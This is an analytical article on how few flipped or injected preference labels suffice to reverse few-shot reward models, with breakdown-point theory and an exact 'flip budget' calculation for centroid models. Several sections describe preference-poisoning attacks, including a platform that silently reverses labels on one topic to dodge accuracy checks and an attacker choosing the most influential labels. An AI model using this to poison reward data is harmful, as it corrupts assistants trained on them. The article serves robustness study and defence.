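# How many corrupted preference labels it takes to change a reward model built from few examples

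## Reward models built from few labels, and how labels go wrong

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use these scores to choose the best of several candidate responses and to filter training data, but they mainly use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In RLHF, the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the assistant toward whatever scores well, so errors in the reward model carry over to the assistant.

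Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives an example in which the preferred answer is cautious and admits uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and leaves out an important caveat. The label doesn't show why that answer was preferred. Caution, completeness and length would each explain the choice equally well, and only more pairs can distinguish between them.

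Ordinary reward models are trained on many preference pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, lists 82,000, about 50,000 of them from two public collections. A few-shot reward model is trained on roughly ten to a few hundred. People build such models when labels are expensive or when the preferences belong to a particular group. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026), for example, is concerned with communities whose preferences a general-purpose language model cannot reliably judge. One wrong label is 2 percent of a set of fifty pairs, but only about 0.001 percent of a set of 82,000.

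### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable, by minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The formula already allows for some error, because it gives labels that contradict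 the scores a low but nonzero probability. Such labels should be most common when the two responses are nearly equal in quality. The formula doesn't account for errors that follow other patterns.

A reward model computes its scores from embeddings, the vectors of numbers by which a language model represents texts. A typical model with eight billion parameters uses 4,096 numbers per embedding. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the default architecture, in which a linear layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a score. A developer with tens of thousands of preference pairs can retrain the whole language model along with that layer. Few-shot designs mostly leave the language model unchanged and train a small scorer on top of it. A linear scorer fitted to preference pairs by the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic head.

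Linearity has a convenient consequence. Write e(x, y) for the embedding of response y to prompt x, and θ for the weights of the scorer. The gap between the scores of the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻ is

θ · e(x, y⁺) − θ · e(x, y⁻) = θ · d, where d = e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻).

The scorer uses only d, the difference between the features of the two replies. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) points out that scoring each reply and subtracting gives the same number as scoring the difference. The preference signal in its experiments was present but weak. A linear probe (a small classifier on a model's internal states) picked the preferred reply in about 61 percent of held-out pairs, and a nonlinear probe did so in about 65 percent.

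### The centroid reward model

The simplest way to get a direction out of n preference pairs is to average their feature differences:

w = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n, with score s(x, y) = w · e(x, y).

The centroid reward model scores a response by how far its embedding lies along a direction w, which is the average difference between the preferred and rejected embeddings in each labeled pair. This is the same as w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the centroid (the average) of the preferred embeddings and μ⁻ is the centroid of the rejected ones. The model needs no training and has no settings to tune.

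One could also rank responses by how much closer they lie to μ⁺ than to μ⁻. This sounds like a different rule but gives the same ranking. Take the squared distance of an embedding e to the rejected centroid, subtract its squared distance to the preferred one, and multiply out:

‖e − μ⁻‖² − ‖e − μ⁺‖² = 2 (μ⁺ − μ⁻) · e + ‖μ⁻‖² − ‖μ⁺‖² = 2 w · e + constant.

The term ‖e‖² cancels, and the constant is the same for every response. Comparing two responses removes it, and what remains is twice the difference of their centroid scores. (The distances have to be squared ones. Without the squares the two rankings can differ.)

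Galatolo and Beloucif tested models from three families on three standard preference datasets and found that the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses mostly overlap, but their centroids are distinct. Along the main axis of variation, the difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine combinations. When they shuffled the labels at random, the two centroids merged, because differences with random signs average out to zero. They also report a standardized distance of 2.6 to 3.8 between the two groups. In one dimension, a gap of that size would let a single cut-off sort nine in ten responses correctly. The accuracy of their linear probes is a better guide to how well the groups can be separated, and it reached only around 60 percent on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a little over 75 percent on Nectar, another dataset.

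Two responses to one prompt differ in wording, length, tone and content, and most of these differences have little to do with which response is better. The feature differences of individual pairs therefore point in many directions and mostly cancel, which leaves w comparatively small and so easier for corrupted labels to change.

### Designs in use

Working systems are more elaborate than a plain centroid, but they often still use averages. The clearest example with very few labels is *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, a July 2025 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and IBM. Its method has three steps.

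1. Put each labelled example into a template that asks which response better meets a stated criterion, or whether a single response meets it. Run the language model on it, record the output of every attention head (one of the many small units through which a model combines information from different words) at the last token, and average these outputs over the examples.
2. Select the heads that matter. A search of 600 steps tries out sets of heads and shifts toward those with which the model judges a group of validation examples well.
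3. To score a new response, ask the model whether it meets the criterion, overwrite the selected heads with the stored averages, and read off the probability of the answer "Yes".

This method does not retrain the language model. The labels affect both the averages and the selection of heads. But the last step runs through a neural network, so the score is not linear in the average, and the algebra of the centroid model does not carry over.

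The main test was RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. The comparison was with language models acting as judges, which were prompted to name the better response with either no examples or eight. Overall accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Base model | Judge, no examples | Judge, 8 examples | Activation Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 57.9 | 50.7 | 68.8 |
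| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.0 | 74.6 | 77.2 |

For reference, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 87.6. The Activation Reward Model's advantage did not extend to the safety questions, where it scored 78.0 percent and the eight-example judge based on Qwen scored 80.0. The Activation Reward Model was limited to 130 labeled examples for each of the benchmark's four parts. Most of these added little, since 12 examples brought the Qwen version of the model to 76.1 and gave it about four of the five points it gained over the judge without examples.

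A second test shows how far a few labels can move a model. Language models that act as judges tend to favor long responses, so the same researchers built pairs in which the wrong answer had been padded out. The Qwen judge chose correctly in 1.4 percent of these pairs without examples, and in 78.4 percent after steering with 80 labelled examples. Those labels were sound, but the procedure doesn't check that they are, and 80 labels that favored the padded answers would probably also have a considerable effect.

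*Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an older relative of the centroid model that keeps several centroids per class, called prototypes. The prototypes start as averages of preferred and of rejected embeddings. The model replaces each response's embedding with a weighted mixture of the prototypes in its class, then computes the score with a linear layer. A response that lies too far from all existing prototypes becomes a new one, so a single unusual response with the wrong label can become a prototype of the wrong class. The smallest training set had 979 pairs, which is hardly few-shot. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs a similar amount of data, 1,000 labelled examples. It counts how often each internal feature of a language model is active on preferred and on rejected responses, keeps the 128 features with the largest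 surplus on either side, and trains a small network on those. Here too, the labels first affect the model through a difference between two averages.

Another approach is to generate additional preference pairs from the existing labels. LENS, introduced in *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), does this without writing any text. A small generative network compresses the embeddings of the labelled responses, adds a little random noise, and expands them into new, slightly different embeddings. LENS then pairs preferred embeddings, real or synthetic, with rejected ones across the whole set and trains a small scoring network on these pairs. Tao and colleagues mostly started from 1,000 labelled pairs, but when they started from 100, enlarging the set fourfold improved the responses that the reward model selected. Their score from a separate, stronger reward model rose from 0.68 to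 0.93.

Combining seed responses into new pairs also copies any labeling errors. If ten of a hundred seed labels are reversed, ten good responses sit among the rejected embeddings and ten bad ones among the preferred, so 1,900 of the 10,000 possible combinations contain at least one misplaced response. For a centroid model, the average difference over all combinations of the seed embeddings is still μ⁺ − μ⁻. The direction w is therefore the same as the one computed from the hundred seeds, errors included, and the 10,000 pairs offer no more protection than the hundred did. This calculation does not carry over exactly to LENS, which uses a nonlinear scorer. Tao and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee that synthetic pairs keep the order of their originals up to a bounded error, but it is informative only if the original order was right. Their main experiments vary the noise, the base model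 and the number of seeds, but not the share of wrong labels.

Galatolo and Beloucif extend a small set of human labels more directly. They fit a linear probe on up to 500 labeled pairs, use it to label some 50,000 more, and train the assistant on those, which makes about a hundred machine-made labels for each human one.

Finally, one can try to fit a direction for every single person. In Reward Basis Decomposition, presented in November 2026 by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the score that user u gives to a response is

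r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

The columns of the matrix V are a few candidate directions, w̄ holds the weights that all users share, and δ_u is the deviation of user u. A Bradley-Terry fit with penalties on large weights determines all three together. On two real datasets with records of who labelled what, the shared direction accounted for all of the gain. On one of them it beat the ready-made reward model that Eldagla and colleagues started from by three percentage points, and setting every δ_u to zero made no measurable difference. They then fitted only the deviation for 60 new users, from 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs each. This never beat giving the new user the shared direction, and with 5 pairs it was 1.2 points less accurate. A test on artificial users with planted disagreements confirmed that the method finds personal directions where they are strong. Such differences may be weaker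 in real data, or take another form. Either way, five labels from one person seem to carry more noise than information about how that person differs from everyone else.

With only one candidate direction and no attacker, 13 of 1,000 fitted users ended up with a negative total weight, which reverses every judgment the reward model makes for them.

### Four kinds of bad labels

Bad labels differ in who produces them and in what that party has the power to change.

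| Kind | Who | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | a tired or hurried annotator | labels on the annotator's own pairs, without aim | the texts |
| Shared bias | honest annotators with a common leaning | labels wherever the leaning tips the balance | the texts |
| Hostile flips | an annotator, contractor or platform with a goal | labels of their choosing, up to some number | the texts and the number of pairs |
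| Injection | anyone able to submit pairs | the set, by adding new prompts, responses and labels | the pairs already there |

Carelessness is the mildest of the four, at least on average. If every label has the same chance p of being reversed, whatever the texts, the expected direction is (1 − 2p)w. This is shorter than w but points the same way, so it ranks responses exactly as before. Galatolo and Beloucif cite an agreement between annotators of about 63 percent on HH-RLHF. If all the disagreement came from independent slips, each annotator would have to be wrong on roughly one label in four, and w would shrink to about half its length. The true rate of slips is presumably lower, because people also differ in taste, and an agreement figure doesn't separate the two. But in a set of only fifty pairs, a few careless labels may happen to fall on the pairs that most affect the direction of w.

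A shared bias does not average out. If all annotators lean toward longer answers, the feature differences share a component along the direction of length, and the mean preserves it. Collecting more labels from the same people does not remove it, and neither does a majority vote. Strictly speaking, no label is wrong, since every annotator marked the response they preferred. The selection of texts can introduce a similar bias without any change to the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format and refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. The embeddings can also be biased. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from many countries, Galatolo and Beloucif found distinct centroids in a language model that had only been pretrained, but much weaker separation or none in the version its developers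 had aligned to mainstream preferences.

Hostile flips differ from careless ones only in that somebody chooses them. A label flip swaps which response counts as preferred without changing the texts, so it only turns the feature difference d into −d. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) stress in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that an attacker has to work with the existing comparisons. The attacker can still choose pairs whose reversals add up to a desired effect. The attacker need not be an annotator. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training platform that finds the pairs on a particular topic in a customer's dataset and reverses some or all of their labels. A check of overall accuracy may well miss this, because the pairs on other topics keep their sound labels. The defender has one advantage, which is that flipping a label doesn't change the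 length of d. As Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) note in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the defender can therefore calculate before training how much each flip could do, without knowing whether any labels have been flipped. They show this for a method that trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it follows immediately for a centroid model.

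Injecting new preference pairs removes the main restriction on flipping labels, because the attacker also supplies the texts and so chooses the direction and length of the feature differences, within the range of embeddings that actual text can produce. A long difference can distort a plain mean badly. The mean's breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make the answer arbitrarily wrong, is practically zero. The sound pairs remain in the set, however, and continue to pull the other way. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyzes an attacker who knows the whole set-up and tries to reach a chosen goal with as few additions as possible. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier theory shows that the number of pairs an injector needs grows in proportion to the original dataset. This is a real obstacle to attacking a large developer,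 since 1 percent of 82,000 pairs means writing 820 new ones, but 1 percent of a hundred pairs is only one.

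## What counts as moving the model

Every wrong label changes a centroid reward model a little. Flipping one label among n changes w by −2d/n. Whether ten wrong labels are too many depends on which change in the model would matter. The standard tool in statistics is the breakdown point, which Frank Hampel introduced in 1968 and which David Donoho and Peter Huber simplified for samples of finite size in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, restate the 1983 definition. Take an estimator T and a sample x of n data points, and let x′ be any sample that differs from x in at most k points. Then

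breakdown point of T at x = (1/n) × the smallest k for which the distance between T(x) and T(x′) has no upper limit.

### Five numbers

The sample 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 has a mean and median of 5. Replacing the 9 with 4,984 makes the mean 1,000, and replacing it with 5M − 16 makes the mean any chosen number M. One bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/5 here and 1/n for a sample of n values.

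The median of 2, 3, 5, 6, 4,984 is still 5. Two bad values can shift the median, but only within the range of the three sound ones. Three bad values can set it to any number, since three copies of a number make that number the median. Werner (2021) stresses in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* that breakdown lets an attacker set the result to any value, not just an enormous one. The median's breakdown point for five numbers is therefore 3/5. For n numbers it is (n + 1)/2, rounded down and then divided by n, which is exactly half for a sample of a hundred.

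Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991) showed in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices* that no estimator of a center can do better, provided that shifting all the data by the same amount shifts the estimate by that amount too. The five numbers can illustrate the proof in Davies and Gather (2007), *The Breakdown Point*. Adding 1,000 to the largest three gives 2, 3, 1,005, 1,006, 1,009. Subtracting 1,000 from every number in that list gives −998, −997, 5, 6, 9. The first list differs from the original sample in three places and the second in two. The estimates for the two lists must be exactly 1,000 apart, so at least one of them is 500 or more away from the original estimate. The same argument works with any number in place of 1,000.

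This is the theory behind replacing a mean with a median or a trimmed mean as a defense.

### Why preference labels are different

Somebody who flips labels cannot enter an extreme value like 4,984. Flipping a label leaves the length of its d unchanged, so w can never grow longer than the longest d. Flipping all n labels produces −w, which is as long as w. An injector's vectors are also limited in length, because some text has to produce them. Under a literal reading of the definition, then, the centroid model never breaks down, even though a model that scores along −w ranks every pair of responses backwards.

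The 1983 definition measures how far the weights move, but a linear scorer's rankings depend on the weights' direction. Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, tested two overlapping groups of 100 points each. The ideal boundary would misclassify about 16 percent. When they replaced one point with an extreme outlier, logistic regression misclassified 45 percent, and two other common methods did about as badly. The fitted weights stayed finite, so by the 1983 definition no breakdown had occurred. They propose using the angular breakdown point instead, which is the smallest share of bad data that can turn the weight vector by 90 degrees or more.

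The angle between the old and new weight vectors is a better measure of change, but it can mislead too. Werner gives an example with three items and two features on very different scales. The weights (0.1, 2) and (0.2, −1) put the items in the same order, even though the two vectors are about 166 degrees apart. A slight turn can also reverse a comparison between two responses whose scores were nearly equal. The effect of a turn therefore depends on which responses the model will have to compare.

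Werner counts a ranking model as broken when every nonzero weight has changed sign, reasoning that an inverted order is worse than guessing. One of Werner's theorems shows that outliers cannot guarantee such a reversal in the ranking methods Werner studies, which minimize a ranking loss, when there are at least as many features as data points. A few-shot model with 4,096 features and a hundred pairs easily meets that condition, but the theorem does not cover the centroid model, which is a plain average. Flipping all the centroid model's labels reverses every weight in any number of dimensions, though an attacker seldom needs to do that much.

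### Logistic regression shrinks

A logistic head is a logistic regression on feature differences, so the breakdown of logistic regression is relevant here. In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved that added outliers cannot drive its estimates to infinity, as they can in ordinary linear regression. Statisticians had previously believed they could. With all weights at zero, the model gives each outcome a probability of one half, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69, per data point, wherever the points lie. If the two classes overlap in the original data, very large weights give a probability near zero to the observed outcome of at least one original point, and the loss on such points grows without limit as the weights grow. Beyond some size, weights therefore always produce a higher total loss than zero weights, so the fitted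 weights cannot exceed that size. It depends on the original data and the number of outliers, but not on the outliers' positions.

Outliers can instead shrink the estimate. For a model with k explanatory variables, Croux and colleagues construct 2k added points that pull the weights arbitrarily close to zero. The points lie very far out and carry contradictory labels, so any sizable weight makes the model confidently misclassify one of them. On a real dataset of 39 observations, a single added point could lower accuracy to nearly 50 percent. They warn that this failure is harder to notice than an explosion because the standard errors do not grow.

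Their simulation shows why shrinkage is still the wrong thing to measure in a reward model. They added 11 mislabeled outliers to 100 sound points in two dimensions. The average estimated weights fell from about 0.14 to less than 0.03, but the share of sound points that the model classified correctly fell only from 63.8 to 59.4 percent. Shrinkage alone has even less effect on a logistic head without a constant term, because dividing all its weights by five moves its probabilities toward 50 percent but leaves its rankings unchanged. Croux and colleagues split the weights into a length and a direction, and note that the direction can never break down in their sense, because directions form a sphere, which has no edge they could be pushed to.

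Replacing sound points, unlike adding bad ones, can send the estimate to infinity, which happens if the replacements remove all overlap between the classes. Few-shot sets tend to have no overlap to begin with, because fifty feature differences in 4,096 dimensions almost always allow a perfect fit. Developers therefore add a penalty on large weights. Dong and Guo (2020), in *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression*, proved that the penalized estimate stays bounded under any contamination, and that with p features, replacing 2p points can shrink it to zero. With 4,096 features, that is 8,192 points, more than any few-shot set contains, so the second result doesn't show whether such a model is robust.

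### A perfect score for a useless estimator

An estimator with a high breakdown point can still be useless. Davies and Gather (2005) point out that in logistic regression, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible. The usual way to exclude such estimators is to require that they respect the symmetries of the problem, but this one does. The corresponding reward model gives every response the same score, so flipping labels can't change it, but it can't rank responses either.

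Less absurd estimators can also have a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather cut off an ordinary least-squares estimate at −n and n, which keeps it bounded whatever happens to the data. Xuming He (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, does the same with an estimate of location. For the five numbers above, the mean is 5 and the cut-offs are −5 and 5. One bad value can move the clipped mean from 5 to −5, across its whole permitted range, yet its official breakdown point is still 1. Xuming He advises following the spirit of the definition rather than its letter. That could mean counting a classifier as broken once it does no better than a random guess.

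Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, describes an estimate that has a high breakdown point but can still be badly distorted by a single bad point. It estimates how a cloud of points spreads by finding the cloud's main axes with the usual, fragile method and then measuring the spread along each axis robustly. One bad point can turn the longest axis in any direction. Similarly, a robust average inside a reward model may not protect the model's rankings, so the effect of corrupted labels on the rankings has to be checked directly.

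### The flip budget

The better course is to name the harmful outcome first and then count the flips that produce it. Let S be a set of training pairs, and let M(S) be the reward model that the same procedure yields after someone flips the labels in S. For an outcome E, the flip budget is

B(E) = the smallest number of pairs in any S for which M(S) shows E.

If no set of flips produces the outcome, the budget is infinite. A constant reward model has an infinite budget for every reversal, but it fails any test of accuracy even without an attack, so the budget should be reported with the model's accuracy.

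Clinical researchers do a similar count with the fragility index, the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a trial's result to gain or lose statistical significance. *Fragility measures for typical cases* relates this index to the breakdown point, which measures how much data must be corrupted to make an estimate infinite rather than to reverse significance. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) looks for the smallest set of training labels that would alter one of a classifier's predictions if changed. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten labels out of a hundred, so trying every set is impractical. The method instead estimates the effect of each label and adds labels to the set in order of effect. If retraining confirms that changing a set found this way alters the prediction, the set's size is an upper limit on the budget, because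 a smaller set might also work.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, define the certified radius of a test point as the largest number of label flips that leaves its prediction unchanged, whichever labels an attacker picks. The flip budget is one more than the exact radius. Most certificates prove only a lower bound on the radius, so a low certificate may reflect a weak proof rather than a fragile model.

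Mohgaonkar and colleagues also separate attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from attacks that aim at particular errors. An attack on a reward model can reverse one chosen comparison, promote a target kind of response, or reduce accuracy on held-out comparisons to chance. These outcomes can require very different numbers of corrupted labels. In an invented example, a centroid model learns from a hundred pairs. In 90 of them the preferred response is one unit more helpful and otherwise the same, and in the other ten it is one unit safer. The average difference is w = (0.9, 0.1), with helpfulness first. The held-out comparisons have the same 90 to 10 mix, and the model gets all of them right.

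| Outcome | What has to be specified | Flips needed here |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison reversed | the prompt and the two responses | 1 |
| A kind of response promoted | the responses of that kind, their rivals, and how often they must win | 6 |
| Accuracy at chance | the held-out comparisons | 46 |

The single comparison is between two responses, one a full unit safer and a tenth of a unit less helpful than the other. The safer response wins by 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. Flipping one safety label lowers the weight on safety to 0.08, and the safer response loses by 0.01. Flipping six of the ten safety labels makes that weight negative, so the model prefers the less safe response whenever two responses differ only in safety. The model's held-out accuracy is still 90 percent. Lowering it to 50 percent or less takes 46 flips, all of helpfulness labels. Real feature differences don't divide neatly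 into two groups, but the pattern is realistic. An attacker who reverses only the labels on one topic, as in the platform attack described earlier, is trying to cause the change in the middle row.

As expected, reversing a single comparison takes the fewest flips here. Suppose some set of flips cuts a model's accuracy on 200 held-out comparisons from 75 percent to 50. Ignoring ties, the model now gets at least 50 comparisons wrong that it used to get right. The same flips reversed each of those 50, so none of them needs more flips than general failure does, and most probably need far fewer. An attacker who is free to choose a comparison can therefore always find one that takes no more flips to reverse than it takes to make the whole model fail.

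The rule doesn't extend to every comparison fixed in advance. In the example, a response that is a full unit more helpful and a full unit safer than its rival scores 1.0 higher. Each flip reduces that lead by 0.02, so reversing it takes 51 flips, five more than general failure takes. The number of flips needed to promote a kind of response has no fixed place in the order either. Promoting less safe responses takes 6 flips, and promoting less helpful ones takes 46.

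A developer could therefore truthfully describe this one model as withstanding 45 flipped labels or none. Either figure is meaningful only if the developer also names the outcome and, for the first two outcomes, the comparisons. The starting point matters too. Zhao and colleagues give two versions of their measure, one for the turn away from the true weights and one for the turn away from the weights fitted to the data at hand, and a developer can compute only the second in practice. A flip budget has the same limitation. It counts flips from the labels the developer holds, so if an attacker has already flipped five of the ten safety labels in the example, one more flip is enough to move the model.

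## Counting the flips that reverse a centroid model

For most reward models, a developer can be sure what a set of flipped labels does only by retraining the model on them. A centroid model doesn't need retraining, because the developer can calculate the exact flip budget of any comparison by sorting one list of n numbers. The formulas and worked numbers below are original calculations unless a sentence names a source, though several are similar to published results.

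### The exact count

Take two responses to the same prompt, and let t be the embedding of the one that the model scores higher minus the embedding of the other. The gap between their scores is w · t, which is positive. Multiplying it by n and writing out the average gives

n (w · t) = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = S, where cᵢ = dᵢ · t.

The number cᵢ is pair i's contribution to this verdict. It is positive if the pair's preferred response differs from its rejected one in roughly the same way that the winner of the test comparison differs from the loser, negative if the difference runs the other way, and near zero if the two differences are unrelated.

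Flipping the label of pair i changes w by −2dᵢ/n and therefore the total S by −2cᵢ. If F is the set of flipped pairs, the new total is S minus twice the sum of their contributions. The verdict reverses when this total falls below zero, which happens when the contributions of the flipped pairs add up to more than S/2. The flip budget is the number of contributions, added from the largest down, that it takes for their sum to exceed S/2.

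Let k be the number of pairs found this way. No set of j pairs with j less than k can reverse the model. The contributions of any such set add up to no more than the j largest contributions, and those add up to at most S/2, because k was the first number at which the running sum exceeded S/2. The proof is short because changing one label in a centroid model leaves the contributions of all the other pairs unchanged.

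The number of flips needed is also always finite. The k largest contributions average at least S/n, so their sum exceeds S/2 as soon as k is more than n/2. In a centroid model with a hundred pairs, 51 or fewer well-chosen flips can therefore reverse any verdict.

Suppose that ten pairs make these contributions:

6, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2.

The ten contributions total 10, so reversing the model requires flipping labels whose contributions add up to more than 5. The first contribution exceeds 5 on its own, so flipping that label is enough. The flip takes the total from 10 to −2, although the other nine labels are unchanged and the median contribution stays positive. No other single flip reverses the model. An attacker who controls every label but the first needs three flips, because the next two contributions add up to exactly 5 and flipping both only produces a tie.

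Suppose instead that each of the ten pairs contributes 1. The total is still 10, so the score gap and the Bradley-Terry probability are the same, but the budget is 6. So a large score gap doesn't show that a verdict is hard to reverse. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* reports a similar pattern in trained binary classifiers, where the number of labels needed to change a prediction was correlated with the predicted probability but provided information that the probability didn't.

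The same count works for the average score gap across a whole class of comparisons if we replace t with the average of their difference vectors. This gives the budget of 6 found earlier for promoting less safe responses, because only the ten safety pairs contribute, and they contribute equally. If the attacker must reverse every comparison in the class, not only the average, sorting one list is no longer enough.

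All these budgets assume an attacker who knows the embeddings and the test comparison and chooses the best labels to flip. Random flips would have to change half of all labels to bring the expected total to zero.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved the same formula for a support vector machine, a classifier that normally gives some training points much more weight than others. They showed that if the regularization is strong enough, every training point receives the same weight whatever its label. The prediction is then the sign of a sum in which each term is a training point's label times its similarity to the test point. These terms replace cᵢ, and the smallest successful attack again flips the smallest set of labels whose terms add up to more than half the total. They extended the method to several classes and applied it to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.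 Some test images kept their correct prediction no matter which 1,000 training labels, or 2 percent, were flipped. In a set of a hundred preference pairs, the same share would be two labels. Equal weighting may reduce accuracy somewhat, although they found that it remained competitive.

Computing how to reverse one verdict is easy, partly because overshooting does no harm. Yang and colleagues study an attacker who wants to steer a model to one particular set of weights. Each flip then contributes a vector, and the vectors have to add up to the target exactly. Deciding whether any set of flips comes within a given distance of the target is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They point out that a target close to the original model may still be hard to reach, because the available vectors may not combine in the right direction.

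Testing a verdict by deleting pairs instead of flipping their labels understates how easily corrupted labels can reverse it. Removing pair i subtracts cᵢ from the total, half of what flipping it does, so the removed contributions must add up to more than S, rather than S/2, to reverse the verdict. In the ten-pair example, a single flip can reverse the verdict, but removing two pairs cannot, whichever two are chosen. In general, the flip budget is at most half the number of removals needed, rounded up, and if no contribution is negative, no removal can reverse the verdict. *Datamodels* (2022) also found that changing a neural network's prediction took far fewer relabeled training images than removed ones. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, the experiment gave the most influential training images the label of a likely wrong class, retrained the model 20 times for each number of changed labels, and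 estimated how many it took to change the prediction.

### A guarantee from lengths alone

The exact count requires every feature difference. A weaker guarantee requires only the direction w and an upper limit B on the length of the dᵢ. No contribution can be larger than B‖t‖, so k flips can remove at most 2kB‖t‖ from the total. The verdict is therefore safe unless

k > n (w · t) / (2B‖t‖).

If the developer scales all embeddings to length 1, no feature difference can be longer than 2, so B can be set to 2. An outside auditor could then apply the guarantee without access to the labelled texts.

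Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound for direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. If embeddings have length at most 1, each flip shifts the gradient, the vector that training drives to zero, by at most 2β, where β is a DPO setting. An attacker who has to shift the gradient by a distance G therefore needs at least G/(2β) flips. Both bounds divide the total shift required by the largest shift a single flip can cause.

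The guarantee is usually far too cautious because it allows for every dᵢ pointing exactly along t, while real feature differences spread over many directions. Suppose a hundred differences have length B and spread evenly over 400 directions, so the standard deviation along any one direction is about B/20. Suppose also that their mean along t is B/40. The guarantee then rules out a reversal by one flip but not by two. If the contributions follow a normal distribution, a reversal takes about twelve flips.

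### From contributions to a share of the labels

That figure of twelve comes from a general formula. Let the contributions have mean m and standard deviation s, and let ρ = m/s. If they are normally distributed, the largest share ε of them lies above a cut-off of z standard deviations over the mean. Divided by n, the sum of that share is

mε + s φ(z),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The first term is what the same number of average pairs would contribute, and the second is the surplus from choosing the largest. Setting the sum equal to m/2 and dividing by s gives

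φ(z) = ρ (½ − ε).

For each value of ρ, one ε satisfies this equation. The table below shows an original calculation based on this equation, with the label counts for 20 and 100 pairs rounded up.

| ρ | Pairs that favor the verdict | Share to flip | Of 20 labels | Of 100 labels | Of 10,000 labels | Minimum share, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 2.0% | 1 | 2 | about 200 | 0.2% |
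| 0.2 | 58% | 4.3% | 1 | 5 | about 430 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 11.4% | 3 | 12 | about 1,140 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 84% | 21.1% | 5 | 22 | about 2,110 | 14.6% |
| 2 | 98% | 32.1% | 7 | 33 | about 3,210 | 27.6% |

The ten contributions in the example above have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.3, so ρ is 0.43. The formula gives 9.8 percent, or just under one label in ten, which agrees with the exact budget of 1. The agreement is partly luck in a sample this small, and a developer who has the actual contributions is better off sorting them than using the formula.

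How large ρ is depends on the comparison. If the feature differences spread equally in all directions with standard deviation σ, then

ρ = (‖w‖/σ) cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and t. It is largest for a comparison that lies exactly along w. If 61 percent of the training pairs favored a verdict along w, in line with the accuracy of the linear probe described earlier, ρ would be 0.28 and the share 6.2 percent, or seven labels in a hundred. For a comparison at 60 degrees to w, ρ would be 0.14 and three labels would be enough. Since responses differ mostly in ways unrelated to quality, most comparisons probably lie at a wide angle to w.

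Flipping about 2 percent of the labels reverses a verdict with ρ = 0.1, and this share is the same for any n, whether a hundred or ten thousand. With ten thousand pairs, however, the average contribution is ten standard errors above zero, so the verdict would easily pass any ordinary significance test. The standard error measures how much the average would vary across random samples of honest pairs, so it doesn't account for someone choosing which pairs to flip.

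Economists have faced the same problem with missing data. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) asked what is the smallest fraction of a study's data that could be dropped to change the sign or significance of its result. They found that this fraction depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio, doesn't rise as the sample grows, and can be small even when the statistical model is exactly right and the data contain no gross outliers. In several published studies, dropping less than 1 percent of the data reversed a result, while some other results survived losing 5 or even 10 percent.

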